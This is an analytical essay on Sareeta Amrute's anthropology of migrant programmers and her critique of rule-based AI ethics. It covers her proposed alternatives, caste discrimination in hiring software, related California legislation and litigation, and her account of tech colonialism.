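# Sareeta Amrute's Critique of Mainstream AI Ethics and Her Alternatives

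## Who Sareeta Amrute is and what her study of migrant programmers found

Sareeta Amrute is an Indian American anthropologist who studies race, caste, class and labor in the technology industry. According to The New School's profile page, *Sareeta Amrute*, she has an undergraduate degree in art history from Columbia and a doctorate in anthropology from the University of Chicago, and now teaches strategic design and management at The New School in New York. Earlier she taught anthropology at the University of Washington in Seattle and directed research at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology. Her first book, *Encoding Race, Encoding Class* (2016), won the Diana Forsythe Prize in 2017. She followed it with the essay *Of Techno-Ethics and Techno-Affects* (2019), the article *Bored Techies Being Casually Racist* (2020) and the lecture *Tech Colonialism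 Today* (2020). Her more recent research concerns trust and security online. In *Tech, Power, and Inequality in a Global Context*, Amrute (2022) described following activists on several continents who communicate through a single encrypted platform.

Much of this writing criticizes mainstream AI ethics, which states general principles such as fairness and transparency and leaves firms or professionals to apply them. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, is typical. It lists principles such as non-discrimination, transparency and human oversight, but it has no legal force, so its effect on workplaces depends on how governments and companies apply it. Amrute instead came to the subject by observing people who wrote software for a living.

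### The Berlin study

*Encoding Race, Encoding Class* is an ethnography, which means research by long observation of, and conversation with, people in their ordinary settings. The people were programmers from India who had come to Berlin on a temporary visa, the "German green card." Chancellor Gerhard Schröder announced the scheme in February 2000, after industry associations had argued that Germany was short of engineers. The name flattered it. The visa did not lead to permanent residence, and a holder who lost a job had six months to find another or leave. Even so, the Christian Democrat Jürgen Rüttgers campaigned against it with the slogan *Kinder statt Inder*, "children instead of Indians." By Amrute's count 14,876 programmers came, a quarter of them from India, under a ceiling of 20,000. (She also writes that Germany issued fewer than half of the visas it allowed, which does not square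 with those numbers.)

Amrute did eighteen months of fieldwork between 2002 and 2004 and returned to Berlin for three months in 2006. Wilkinson and Stalcup's 2017 review, *Re-materializing the Immaterial Economy*, mentions a further visit to India in 2010. She interviewed more than fifty Indian programmers, most of them upper-caste Hindus, and thirty-two other people, both managers and programmers, from Germany, the United States, Australia and India. Her study centered on a group of about twenty friends and colleagues. She shadowed six of them at work and knew the rest outside work. She met some of them on a subway platform after they mistook her from a distance for a friend.

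Getting into the offices was harder. Amrute observed five firms over extended periods, but her access was often limited to one interview, a day shadowing a manager or a few weeks with a team. Programmers on short contracts feared that their bosses would think they were wasting time, and some managers worried about trade secrets. Amrute treats this limited access as a finding, since it showed her how insecure the jobs were and how closely firms guarded their knowledge. That is fair, but it also meant she could learn much more about what programmers said about work over dinner than about what happened at their desks.

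A study like this can show that a way of thinking exists and how it works from the inside, including where people's conduct differs from their official account of it, but not how common the pattern is. Amrute does not compare the promotions of Indian and German programmers with similar skills, and she could observe only firms that let her in. Her subjects all had white-collar jobs, and twenty-two of the fifty-odd programmers were women. Wilkinson and Stalcup quote her claim that the programmers' stories are "generalizable as a fundamental condition of life in times of uncertainty." Interviews with a few dozen graduates in one city cannot support a claim that broad, though they can support the narrower claims that follow.

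### Prized and replaceable

Amrute found that some managers valued Indian programmers for their knowledge of India as well as their code. Jan, a project manager at a firm called Globus, told her that his Indian programmers were "a valuable resource." He liked to drop into their work area and ask why Indians worship monkeys or what the color red signifies. The programmers couldn't tell what this had to do with their job, and some suspected the questions were a test of how well they fitted in. Michael, a designer at another firm, thought Indian software testers sat in on meetings outside their expertise because his boss hoped for "cultural knowledge" that would help with the next hire. Other managers hoped for insight into India as a market. Rajeshwari checked code for errors with headphones on to hear the "ding" her software made at each one. In *Raça como Algoritmo*, the open Portuguese translation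 of her 2020 article, Amrute explains that Rajeshwari learned in Berlin to leave one ear uncovered so she could hear her colleagues' questions about India.

So these programmers had a second job that wasn't in their contracts, and it seldom seemed to lead to promotion. Managers described Indians as diligent but uncreative, or as mechanics when the firm needed car designers. An Indian computer scientist whom Amrute met on a plane similarly compared them to stonemasons when the firm needed architects, so the prejudice was not only European. One woman from Hyderabad, on a team that adapted software for different countries, expected to become obsolete as soon as the Indian office understood the workflow. Michael said the industry dreamed of replacing people like her with machine translation, though Indian programmers were still cheaper at the time. Customers would correct the output in return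 for discounts, and the machine would adopt a phrase after four or five matching corrections.

Some managers may simply have worked with weak programmers. In an online exchange that Amrute analyzes, a project manager complained at length that a programmer in Mumbai had done only what the contract spelled out, and another participant replied that Indians merely execute instructions "like machines." A third blamed vague German specifications. A field for male or female, for instance, might hold m/f, m/w or 1/0, and nobody had said which. Hardly anyone took up this explanation. The exchange does not show that the code from Mumbai was good, but it does show people passing over an ordinary explanation in favor of one about what Indians are like. This makes it better evidence for Amrute's argument than the tactless questions about monkeys.

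### Critics who wanted promotion

In an essay on winning the Forsythe Prize, Amrute recalled being most surprised that the programmers tacitly criticized the industry in which they hoped to rise. Mihir, who spent his nights fixing faulty ringtones for a cell phone company, complained that programmers were free to do the work but "not free to move up." He and others argued that since code runs anywhere and crosses borders without a visa, the people who write it should be able to move too. Amrute points out that this complaint was elitist, because it claimed freedom of movement on the basis of skill. Not everyone fully shared it. Meenakshi, who hoped to become a manager, defended the bosses, saying they had clients to satisfy.

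Some programmers expressed their criticism through how they worked. Programmers normally leave comments in their code to tell the next person what each part does. Bipin, who led a team, told Amrute that they had a reason to leave comments out, because a programmer who explains nothing is harder to replace. Amrute interprets this as a way to claim ownership of one's work for a while, in an office where the company owns everything. But Bipin also said that clients set impossible deadlines, and that comments are the first thing programmers skip. Amrute grants that programmers everywhere exploit time pressure. Missing comments are therefore weak evidence of protest by migrants in particular, and her interpretation depends mostly on Bipin's account of the incentive.

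Amrute writes that the programmers lived their class through race, meaning that their ambition and their complaint were linked. Working abroad for a time secured a person's standing in India's new middle class, which seeks private technology careers as an earlier generation sought government jobs. Firms abroad hired Indians partly because of their reputation for long hours and mathematical skill. But the same reputation led firms to see them as suited to routine coding, which blocked the promotions they needed to complete their rise. Srinu, another of the group, stopped writing code for fun on weekends and studied marketing and PowerPoint instead, hoping to escape the label. Meenakshi lost her job when a project ended. For three months she left the flat each morning as if for work, then came back once her flatmate had gone. After three more months the Foreigners' Office threatened her with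 expulsion. She flew home at night, having told only one friend, and her circle saw what had happened as a personal failing.

Amrute uses the word "eros" for pleasures that resist the rule of work over the rest of life. She takes the term from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse by way of the Italian theorist Franco "Bifo" Berardi. Berardi thinks this kind of office work drains the pleasure out of everything around it. Amrute found the reverse in the programmers' kitchens, where they cooked, gossiped and argued late into the night, and mostly refused to let work intrude. But it is hard to say what evidence would count against the concept. When the group took up jogging before work, they could have been doing it for pleasure or, as Wilkinson and Stalcup note in their account of the chapter, as the kind of self-improvement that managers admire. Amrute accepts that leisure serves both purposes.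 If so, the evenings in the kitchen show, contrary to Berardi, that work had not taken over the programmers' lives, but they do not show much resistance to the firms.

In the prize essay she drew a more practical lesson, that coding is labor. It uses the body as well as the mind, it is often dull, and it depends on janitors, cooks, content moderators and customer support staff who are as much a part of the tech industry as the engineers. She argues that seeing coding this way would make it harder for engineers to treat a technical problem as separate from its consequences for other people, and that programmers might join with all the other workers in a firm to decide the conditions and purposes of their work. Her fieldwork supports what she says about the tedium and the aching shoulders, but the alliance with cleaners and moderators is a proposal, and the Berlin programmers she describes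 mostly wanted to become managers.

### Race as algorithm

In the 2020 article, Amrute drew on these observations and later ones from Seattle to develop a general thesis, race as algorithm. She argues that race now works in the tech industry like an algorithm, as a flexible way of sorting people by correlation without any fixed claim about what a race is. She uses "algorithm" to mean a set number of steps for solving a specific problem from specific inputs. Most algorithms sort in the background with little supervision. Over time they can also turn up correlations that nobody built in, and when they rank results they leave a "long tail" of less likely ones below the top.

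Amrute contrasts present-day racial thinking with nineteenth-century race science, which held that inherited traits fitted each race for certain kinds of work. She drew the contrast most plainly in *Understanding Tech Ethics from the Ground Up with Sareeta Amrute*, an interview for The Good Robot. Nobody now needs to establish the truth about "Asianness," she said. People only need to connect being Asian with some tendency, and then predict what a person will buy or what sort of worker they will be. She made no claim of her own about whether races are real. The Berlin material fits this rather well. People attributed the Indians' supposed gift for routine coding to their universities, to mathematics or to fierce competition in crowded home regions, but the Indians stayed in the back office whichever explanation people gave.

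Amrute says the sorting has three results. First, programmers on visas come to look like natural temporary workers, an association she traces to the contract laborers from India and China who replaced slaves on British plantations after 1834. Second, race becomes "diversity," a source of products and markets. Third, open racism appears to be a problem from outside the firm. Her example of this is an anonymous post on a Seattle company's message board about the body odor of Indian colleagues. The post was gone in half an hour, after 73 views, but the division between permanent and temporary staff did not change. Her complaint is that the company had to do nothing more than delete the post, which any decent employer would have done.

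Amrute argues that race itself sorts people, and that this sorting doesn't require software. Jan and Michael's boss did it in conversation. Her claim differs from the familiar one that algorithms are biased, which concerns a piece of software, such as a program that ranks job applicants by their likeness to past hires and so marks down people whom the firm seldom hired before. A firm can repair or withdraw such a program. Amrute calls the exposure of racist algorithms crucial but limited, because it suggests that correcting them would solve the problem.

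A good deal of what Amrute saw in Berlin would fall under what economists have since the 1970s called "statistical discrimination," in which an employer judges individuals by the presumed average of their group. Her concept of an "algorithm" also covers shifts in how the same person is judged. A programmer can be seen as an asset for being Indian in the morning and as a job thief in the afternoon, which an employer's settled estimate of a group's average would not predict. Her concept applies to selling as well as hiring.

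Amrute's starkest example is Amazon, which she told The Good Robot sells white supremacist and Nazi material because there is a niche market for it. A retailer that sorts customers by correlation does not need to decide which view of race is true. Each view can have its own buyers somewhere in the long tail, and the company can regard their beliefs as none of its doing, although it caters to them. Amrute gave no figures for this trade, so the example illustrates the logic but does not show how much of the business depends on it. She added that since she wrote the article, people had become less willing to accept such markets as mere variety, a change she credited largely to the movement for Black lives in the United States. In her view, some of the excesses had been curbed, but tech companies still tended to assume that they should market to anything they legally could.

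## Ethics as a list of rules and ethics as attunement

Amrute (2020), in *Tech Colonialism Today*, asked for an ethics that would be "something more than a list of rules" and would not serve as cover for corporate misdeeds. A company can publish a list of ethical principles and still market anything it legally can. Amrute made this argument in her November 2019 keynote at EPIC, a conference for ethnographers who work in industry, so her criticism reached people inside the companies she had in mind.

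Amrute has not set out her case against rules as a single argument. Readers can reconstruct it from the keynote, the Forsythe Prize essay and her interview with The Good Robot, but they have to order the premises themselves.

### The case against rules

In the prize essay, Amrute argues that nobody can foresee everything a digital product will do once people use it. She compares software with bridges. Engineers can test whether a bridge will withstand traffic and weather, but testing software shows that it works within the limits of the project and very little about what people or bots will do with it later. She concludes that good intentions and good testing are "not enough," and that a firm should have a department that keeps asking what its products have done to communities. This is hard to dispute, but it is not an argument against rules, since a duty to review every product after release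 is also a rule.

Amrute also suspects that firms use rules as cover, and her best example is Twitter. She told The Good Robot that activists had got the company to include caste, the hereditary ranking found above all in South Asia and its diaspora, in its hate speech policy, but that the menu for reporting abuse had no entry for it. She put the delay at more than ten years, though she said she couldn't remember the dates. Without the entry, Twitter could not count the abuse, and Dalits, the people whom caste oppresses most, could not invoke the policy meant to protect them.

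One of the interviewers suspected that Twitter had wanted to avoid a flood of complaints. Amrute thought the reason might instead be that the teams that build the product hold the power in a tech company, and the policy team can't make them do anything. If she is right, the case shows neglect rather than a deliberate cover-up. Neglect still supports her argument, because the written policy made the problem look solved.

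Amrute's remaining premise is that when an official account of a workplace or product doesn't fit some people, they are well placed to see what is wrong with it. The prize essay gives a good example from Diana Forsythe, the anthropologist after whom the prize is named. Forsythe found that migraines made patients fear brain tumors and strokes. The neurologists had missed this fear, which came out only in long interviews after the appointment. The patients were mostly wrong about the tumors, but they knew better than the neurologists what a consultation had to deal with. This is an advantage, but a narrower one than being right about what has gone wrong.

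Amrute concludes from these premises that ethics must be a continuing practice that starts from what such people notice and gets its force from collective pressure.

### Attunement

In *Of Techno-Ethics and Techno-Affects*, Amrute (2019) proposed attunement, a practice through which digital workers can train themselves to recognize ethical problems while they are still emerging. Attunement means noticing, through one's own position and body, that a situation does not match the official story about it, and criticizing it from that standpoint.

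In the keynote, attunement starts when a person finds that the stories of power and prestige around them do not fit their own experience. This mismatch enables them to tune in to the situation, and then to criticize it, imagine another way to organize things, and act on what they have imagined. Then they start again ("Lather-rinse-repeat"). Repeating the process keeps attention on who gets to decide, who takes part and who may dissent. Mihir, the Berlin programmer stuck working on ringtones, got as far as criticizing and imagining but had no way to act.

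Attunement starts from the ethics people already have. Amrute told The Good Robot that every technologist has an ethic, though it may be unspoken or only half conscious, and may show only in how they make things. She wants researchers to find out what these everyday ethics are, then look at the people on the edges of the same workplace and ask why they come in every day.

### Refusal and the water filter

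The keynote listed eight practices, including joining existing movements, passing on what others already know instead of always making something new, and starting from pleasure. The most concrete is refusal, which means declining to take part in something one knows to be harmful. Amrute takes it from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's idea of "informed refusal." Refusal can also mean leaving some things unknown, or declining to appear in someone else's story about help or diversity.

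Amrute's example from inside a company is Project Maven, under which Google supplied the US military with AI to analyze drone footage. She says staff resistance led to a walkout and a rollback. Google did let the contract lapse, although the famous walkout of November 2018 was about sexual harassment. In the same talk, Amrute says people are discouraged from acting by the notion that others will replace anyone who stops. That happened with Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors, including Palantir. The refusal still kept Google's engineers from doing work they thought wrong, which may be reason enough for it.

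Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network in New Zealand, wants institutions to include Māori categories in how they govern data, so that the knowledge in it, which the network regards as *taonga*, or treasure, stays under tribal control. Its refusal is different in that the network does not object to data as such, but wants the tribes to write the many rules this control requires.

Amrute illustrates the practice of thinking "at the margins" of one's task with a case from Lilly Irani's book *Chasing Innovation*. Irani shadowed designers creating a new water filter for India. They discovered excess fluoride, which damages teeth and bones, in the local water. The villagers they interviewed cared a great deal about water quality, but fluoride was not part of the project, so the designers had to keep improving a filter that already worked. Amrute concludes that people should pay attention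 to such marginal knowledge and turn it into new projects. She adds that ethnographers increasingly face the same pressure to make something useful fast, which narrows their attention to problems they can solve.

The case fits her theory less neatly than she suggests. The designers noticed the problem, but they lacked the authority to change the brief, or a client who would pay for a different one. More attunement would not have helped them much, but an ordinary contract clause requiring the team to report any health hazard, and the client to respond, might have. The case does support her insistence on asking who gets to decide.

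### Three principles of her own

The prize essay, which predates the keynote, itself offers "a few simple principles." Two are that coding is labor and that nobody can fully predict the effects of digital technologies. The third is that data triggers obligations. Amrute points out that scientists long took cells, plants and knowledge from colonized peoples without permission or payment. Medicine now has rules about permission, but she wrote that tech firms routinely collect data without comparable rules. She would treat data as something given, which calls for a return, and she wants firms to work out the terms with the communities it comes from.

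Amrute appears to reject principles that someone fixes from above and then treats as final. She closes the essay by saying that listening to how people live may sometimes yield principles, and that these should leave a problem open "to surprise and to revision." She told The Good Robot that she wasn't sure what role policy frameworks played but that "we can't do without them." People who want to hold the powerful to account need a policy to point to. In her view, policies record what is already happening in practice, and the real change comes from conversations and from groups that build up pressure.

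This is consistent, but it narrows the gap between her and the people she criticizes. "Data triggers obligations" is about as general as anything in UNESCO's Recommendation. An engineer could not use it to work out which community a billion scraped web pages came from, or what would count as a fair return. Her principle differs in where it comes from and who may revise it. Amrute calls the ethics she wants techno-ethics, an ethics of technology that aims to reduce relations of domination. That aim is clearly a principle too, and it never seems to come up for revision.

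### What happened near Seattle

Her own fieldwork is a harder test of attunement, although she does not present it as one. *Immigrant Sensibilities in Tech Worlds* (2020) follows Indian and Chinese tech workers in the suburbs around Microsoft's campus, where harassment of immigrants had increased since Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Police chiefs and federal attorneys came to community meetings to explain the difference between a hate crime and a "hate incident." A hate crime requires injury, damage to property or a reasonable fear of harm. Police may record a hate incident, but nobody can prosecute it. At one meeting the organizer showed a series of real cases on a screen, and only one, in which two men had tailgated a woman, might have counted as a crime. In another, a man at a gas station had asked someone, "Are you Hispanic or Muslim?", and the police chief said it sounded like the beginning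 of a joke.

Philip, who had come from Taiwan and worked on hospital software, told Amrute that people had followed him home and shone headlights through his living room window. A man let his dog foul the edge of Philip's lawn every day for more than two weeks. Philip bought cameras, put the videos online and complained to the city council, but nothing came of it. The footage was grainy, the dog stayed just outside the property line, and nothing proved a motive. Amrute watched the videos with him and thought that someone did seem to be watching the house. The police store such reports to build a picture of possible future threats, so they had some use for what Philip noticed, even though reporting it didn't help him.

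Amrute uses the term "the sensate" for impressions like these, which people perceive but cannot turn into public dissent. Some people who had felt racism used it as a reason to rank their own group above other immigrants. At another meeting, two campaigners for more Green Cards, which give permanent residence, argued that Indian engineers were skilled, law-abiding and unfairly kept waiting. In the following months, Amrute repeatedly heard that educated programmers were worth more to the country than Uber drivers.

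Philip went through nearly every step of the keynote's sequence. He perceived the mismatch, criticized it, acted, and did it all again the next night. But he did this alone, and the Green Card campaigners, who worked together, went wrong in their criticism. When Parikh, in *The Sensible, the Sensate, and Dissensus*, asked how such research could help create a new immigrant politics, Amrute answered that there is an "extra step" between registering dissatisfaction and democratic dissent. Someone has to care for what people sense and develop it. She wanted her future work to draw attention to the people who do this, and she credited Dalit feminist activists with much of it. Her answer is sensible and fits the keynote's advice to join existing movements. But it makes political organizing the hardest part of the method, and the idea of tuning in offers little guidance on how to organize.

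Something similar happens inside firms. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 technologists and found that colleagues often dismissed ethical complaints that were based on personal experience. A woman of color on a virtual reality team saw white hands in place of her own. She asked for a choice of skin colors and for controls that a person with one hand could use, first citing research on why diversity attracts users and then describing her own experience. She was told that nobody had asked for it, and the team made the hands gray. Complaints backed by numbers were more successful. Widder worries that this success leads firms to discount experience even further. That may be so, but the success also suggests that people who notice a problem would benefit from collecting numbers on it.

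### When people notice different things

People may still disagree even when everyone is listened to. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed fourteen people who design, study or govern AI tools against human trafficking and who broadly share a commitment to fighting exploitation. N, who worked on a chatbot for possible victims, assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, collects no internet addresses and has a button for leaving quickly. E, who searches the dark web for traffickers, regarded protecting data at all costs as "kind of a hindrance to the cause" and wanted to link as much data as possible. N and E had each noticed something real, but A, who also worked on investigations, had almost nothing to say when the interviewers raised racial profiling.

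These interviews support Amrute's view that what people notice depends on their situation. They also show why ethics can't consist only of noticing, since attunement offers no way to decide between N and E.

She has not answered this objection directly, but one can build a reply from her work. Attunement is meant to reduce domination and keep attention on who decides, not to serve as a procedure for reaching verdicts. On this view, E is more than an observer whose impression differs from N's, because E has power over people who have no say in what happens to their data. The next step is to ask them. (The study did not interview any survivors.) This reply is good but incomplete, since E could answer that the trafficker is the one doing the dominating, and that privacy protects him. To get further, one would need to know how many victims each approach finds and how many it exposes, and then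 decide how to weigh the two. Survivors may well disagree about that too, and at some point somebody has to write down a rule.

### Do written principles change anything?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, is much harsher on rules than Amrute is. He calls AI principles meaningless, because people disagree about what words like "fairness" require; isolated, because the industry around them largely ignores ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. He cites an experiment in which telling software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics had no discernible effect on what they did.

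Much of this critique can be answered. A vague term can introduce a list of detailed requirements, which only have to be clear enough for a non-philosopher to tell whether a firm has met them. Some vagueness in the general term is even useful, because the common measures of fairness conflict mathematically when two groups differ in how often they have the trait a system predicts and the predictions are imperfect. In such cases, a risk score generally cannot mean the same thing for both groups and also produce the same error rates in each. No guideline can settle in advance which measure is right for both hospitals and courts, but it can require developers to choose a measure, give reasons and publish the choice. The law can make such guidelines enforceable. Telling people to consider a code of ethics is a weak intervention, so its failure is little evidence that a policy backed by audits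 would fail too.

This defense answers the charge of vagueness rather well, but it is weaker against Amrute's complaint about power. Many guidelines already call for firms to consult the people their products affect. The firm still chooses whom to consult and what to do with the answers, and the product team can still ignore the policy team.

The evidence on practice is mixed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. Practitioners have become more aware of ethical problems, and more companies have formal policies, dedicated staff and routine tests for bias. Some count good documentation toward an employee's performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work low priority compared with building and shipping products, and more than 100 report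 that the guidance is too abstract to apply. Most of the research consists of interviews, and only two studies ran controlled experiments, so part of the improvement may be that people have learned what to tell an interviewer. Five of the nine researchers who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, which if anything makes their criticism of corporate priorities more credible.

Companies also have a patchy record of keeping public promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3 percent. On protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI system, which a thief could copy), the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. The scores depend on what companies disclose, so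 a firm with excellent security would score badly if it disclosed nothing about it. Still, outsiders need some way to check a promise before they can hold a company to it.

Law does seem to influence companies. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners get money and staff for ethical work by pointing to regulations, including ones that have not yet taken effect. This supports Amrute's remark that people need a policy to point to. But she expected the pressure to come mainly from colleagues organizing, while in these studies much of it comes from the legal department.

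## Caste, tech colonialism and the Majority World

Amrute thinks that promising to include more people, as companies and governments often do, is not enough of a response to complaints about biased technology. "I'm not against access," she said in 2022, but she wants to know on what terms a group comes in, what it is joining, and what others then extract from it.

She analyzes these questions through racial capitalism, the view that capitalism profits partly by creating and using racial differences. She told Parikh that it has at least three characteristics: exclusion, stratification and surplus value. Exclusion concerns people who are not yet customers, so they are a future market. Stratification concerns people whose labor companies can buy cheaply. Surplus value concerns people from whom companies can draw new value, for instance by selling their culture or hiring them as experts on a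 promising market. One group can be in all three positions at once. The Berlin programmers were in at least two, as routine coders and as guides to India.

Predatory inclusion is a way of drawing new value from people. The sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom, who studied for-profit colleges in the United States, uses the term for including a group in a market on terms that exploit it. Amrute applies it to products that appear to serve a population but don't. Ranjit Singh, her colleague at Data & Society, gave an example in an interview with Hom, *AI and the Majority World*. Lenders in Kenya are experimenting with software that uses people's social relations to predict whether they will repay loans. This lending gives people already in financial trouble access to credit, but at high interest rates.

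Singh called such lending predatory "to a certain extent," and the hedge is reasonable. A lender may charge more because many of the loans fail, or because the borrowers can't get loans elsewhere. Default rates and profits would help to distinguish these reasons, but Singh gave neither. Amrute's broader account has a similar problem. If excluding people, underpaying them and valuing them highly all count as racial capitalism, it is hard to say what treatment of a racial group would not. This is a serious weakness in a causal theory, but it matters less if the account is used as a list of questions to ask about a product, which is mostly how Amrute uses it.

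### How a hiring tool can learn caste

Caste is a good test of her argument because a firm can hire many Indians, and so appear diverse when it counts only its Asian employees, while still excluding people from oppressed castes. Amrute told Parikh that the H-1B, a temporary American visa for skilled workers, and similar schemes bring in mostly upper-class, upper-caste men.

In *Want to Know About the Future of AI Equity?*, Amrute (2023) explained how software could make caste discrimination worse. Hiring tools that favor applicants who resemble current employees often select for particular colleges, hobbies and affiliations. If a firm's Indian engineers mostly attended institutions that long excluded oppressed castes, such a tool could disadvantage applicants from those castes based on their college, without any data on caste. Tenant-screening software could do the same using language and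 neighborhood. Amrute was extending to caste what researchers had found about race and gender, and she acknowledged that there was little research on automation and caste.

In October 2025, the journalist Nilesh Christopher reported in MIT Technology Review on a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had to complete 105 sentences by choosing between caste groups. It chose the stereotyped answer in about three-quarters of them, making the clever man a Brahmin, from the top of the caste hierarchy, and the sewage cleaner a Dalit. Forced choices show what a model associates with each caste, but not how it would rank two engineers, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5. The article also described one case closer to hiring. The sociologist Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to polish the English in a fellowship application, and it changed his surname to Sharma, which Indians associate with the upper castes.

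Amrute told The Good Robot that firms should probably stop using résumé screeners for now and rebuild them "with completely different values." She said that having a name with "accents on" it now counts against an applicant almost immediately. A rebuilt tool might instead flag these applicants for the human reviewer to look at more closely.

Pausing the software would leave the decisions to people, who also discriminate, and Amrute did not discuss this drawback. In a 2007 study, Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell sent matched applications to Indian companies and found that applicants with Dalit names were less likely to hear back. The rebuilt tool would also do little about caste. It would help an upper-caste engineer with an Indian name as much as a Dalit one, and because upper-caste engineers get most of the visas, it would mostly help them. By Amrute's standard, the firm should ask which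 castes the Indians it brings in come from, but few American firms would have any record of that.

### Two bills and a lawsuit

Amrute hoped two California bills would lay the foundation for finding out. SB-403 would have added caste by name to the state's civil rights laws, defining it as a person's perceived position in a social ranking based on inherited status. AB-331 would have required the makers and users of automated decision tools to audit them for discrimination and publish the results. AB-331 covered every group that California law protects, so together the bills would have explicitly outlawed caste discrimination by software.

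Opponents said that SB-403 would enable racial or religious discrimination against South Asian Hindus. Amrute replied that the bill added to existing law, under which such discrimination would remain illegal. The bill also covered every religion and country of South Asia, as well as inherited ranks in Africa, Latin America and Japan. She was right about the bill's text, but her reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Many opponents feared that the bill would stereotype Hindus and lead officials to suspect them, and a law against religious discrimination only partly remedies that.

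In 2020 the agency now called the California Civil Rights Department sued Cisco and two of its managers after an engineer said he had been treated unfairly because of his caste. Amrute told Parikh that year that the case made it "clear" that caste oppression was part of the everyday workings of the tech industry, but a complaint that had not been tested in court could not make that clear. In a 2022 appeal, judges held that the engineer's private arbitration agreement could not stop the state from suing (California Civil Rights Department, 2022). They also held that the trial court should have considered his fears for his family's safety in India before it refused him anonymity. The anonymity ruling supports Amrute's point that caste discrimination often stays hidden because people fear reprisals.

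*Caste discrimination case against two Cisco engineers is dismissed* (Bharath, 2023) reported in April 2023 that the California Civil Rights Department had dropped its claims against both men but was still suing Cisco. The Hindu American Foundation, in *Mediation conference for California Civil Rights Department and Cisco set for May*, called the case "a cautionary tale" about SB-403. The managers' ordeal gives this view some support, though dropping the claims did not establish what had happened at Cisco. LatestLaws' *U.S. Court penalises California State department in Caste Discrimination Lawsuit* (2024) described $2,000 in sanctions against the department as a "verdict," but sanctions punish a party's conduct in a lawsuit and do not decide whether anyone discriminated. Business Standard's *CasteGate* (2026), a sponsored announcement for a documentary by critics of the campaign against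 caste discrimination, reported no ruling on the claims against Cisco as of November 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-403 in October 2023. In his veto message, reprinted in JURIST's *California governor vetoes anti-caste discrimination bill* (2023), he called the bill "unnecessary" because existing categories such as ancestry already covered caste. The law was less settled than he suggested, and Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Deems Caste Bias Already Illegal, But Case Law Is Scarce* (2023) quoted lawyers who wanted legislators to clarify the point. If Newsom was right, Amrute's side lost little legal protection through the veto, but they did lose the signal to employers that she had wanted.

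AB-331 also failed. An Assembly committee held it back on May 18, 2023, the day Amrute's article appeared, and it died the following January, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 331* (2023). A successor, AB 2930, failed as well. Its sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, tried again with AB 1018, a bill to tell people when software makes an important decision about them and let them appeal if it goes wrong. It had more than 70 opponents, and CalMatters (2025) reported in September that she had postponed it until 2026.

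California has made narrower rules instead. Since October 2025, regulations from its Civil Rights Council have made explicit that employment discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools. If caste counts as ancestry, they already forbid a screener that discriminates by caste, but they do not require firms to publish audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 947. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and requires a human to corroborate the output when they rely on it primarily. No other state has such a ban. It protects people who already have a job, but not applicants rejected by a résumé screener.

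Caste would have been hard to account for even in the audits that Amrute wanted. An employer rarely knows an applicant's caste, so an auditor would have to guess it from surnames or ask applicants, many of whom have good reason to conceal it.

### Is the tech industry colonial?

In the 2019 keynote, Amrute argued that relations between the tech industry and people outside its circle of power have the features of colonial rule. She calls this tech colonialism. Her historical model is the East India Company, a trading firm with its own army that governed large parts of India until the British government took over in 1858. The company also collected knowledge of the country's people, plants, languages and political systems, and reclassified it in ways that later shaped independent India.

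Amrute finds five features of a colonial relation in the industry. The first is hierarchy. A small and fairly uniform group, mostly in Silicon Valley, believes it is best placed to manage human life with algorithms, an attitude the journalist Meredith Broussard calls "techno-chauvinism." Amrute adds that graduates of the elite Indian Institutes of Technology share this faith in themselves as upper-caste men. As evidence of extraction, she points to the mining of metals for devices, traced by the historian Nathan Ensmenger. For exploitation, she cites Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who studied people paid by the task on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They found that the platforms hide these workers and make it hard for them to organize or earn a decent income.

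Uneven consequences means that the harms of new technology mostly reach people with little power, as when facial recognition fails on dark skin. Paternalism means offering people solutions for their own good without letting them participate fully in devising those solutions. Amrute has the least evidence for paternalism. The closest evidence is Lilly Irani's finding that designers in India treat folk techniques as inspiration for expert-led solutions, and so keep the title of innovator for themselves.

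Amrute says the theory of colonialism needs amending to fit the present. States and companies have become more entangled, with firms promising to protect data while profiting from markets in it. Former colonies and regional powers, among them India, China and Israel, now export technology, some of which governments can use to control their populations. And the South has spread through the North, so that methods first tried on colonized people are now used everywhere. These amendments make the account more accurate, but they also make it harder to say what is specifically colonial, since a government that spies on its own citizens is usually called authoritarian, not colonial.

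Amrute is more convincing on "data colonialism," the idea that companies now take personal data as empires took land and goods. She associates this idea with Nick Couldry, Ulises Mejias and Shoshana Zuboff. She agrees that data collection matters but thinks the focus on it is too narrow, because it leaves out minerals and the particular position of former colonies and people who are still colonized. Companies collect data from residents of every country, including the richest, so we can't identify who is being colonized from data collection alone, and the location of the mines is better evidence.

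Still, the analogy may stretch too far. Amrute counts women, immigrants in Europe, and Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities in North America among the colonized. By this account the Berlin programmers were colonized too, although they had chosen to come. The East India Company conquered and taxed people, whereas a worker on Mechanical Turk can log off, though they lose the income. Amrute could reply that colonial control was often partial or indirect, and that she means a relationship, which does not require conquest. That is fair, but her examples come from different companies and places. They show that each feature exists somewhere in the industry, but not that the same people suffer all five as parts of one system, as colonial subjects did.

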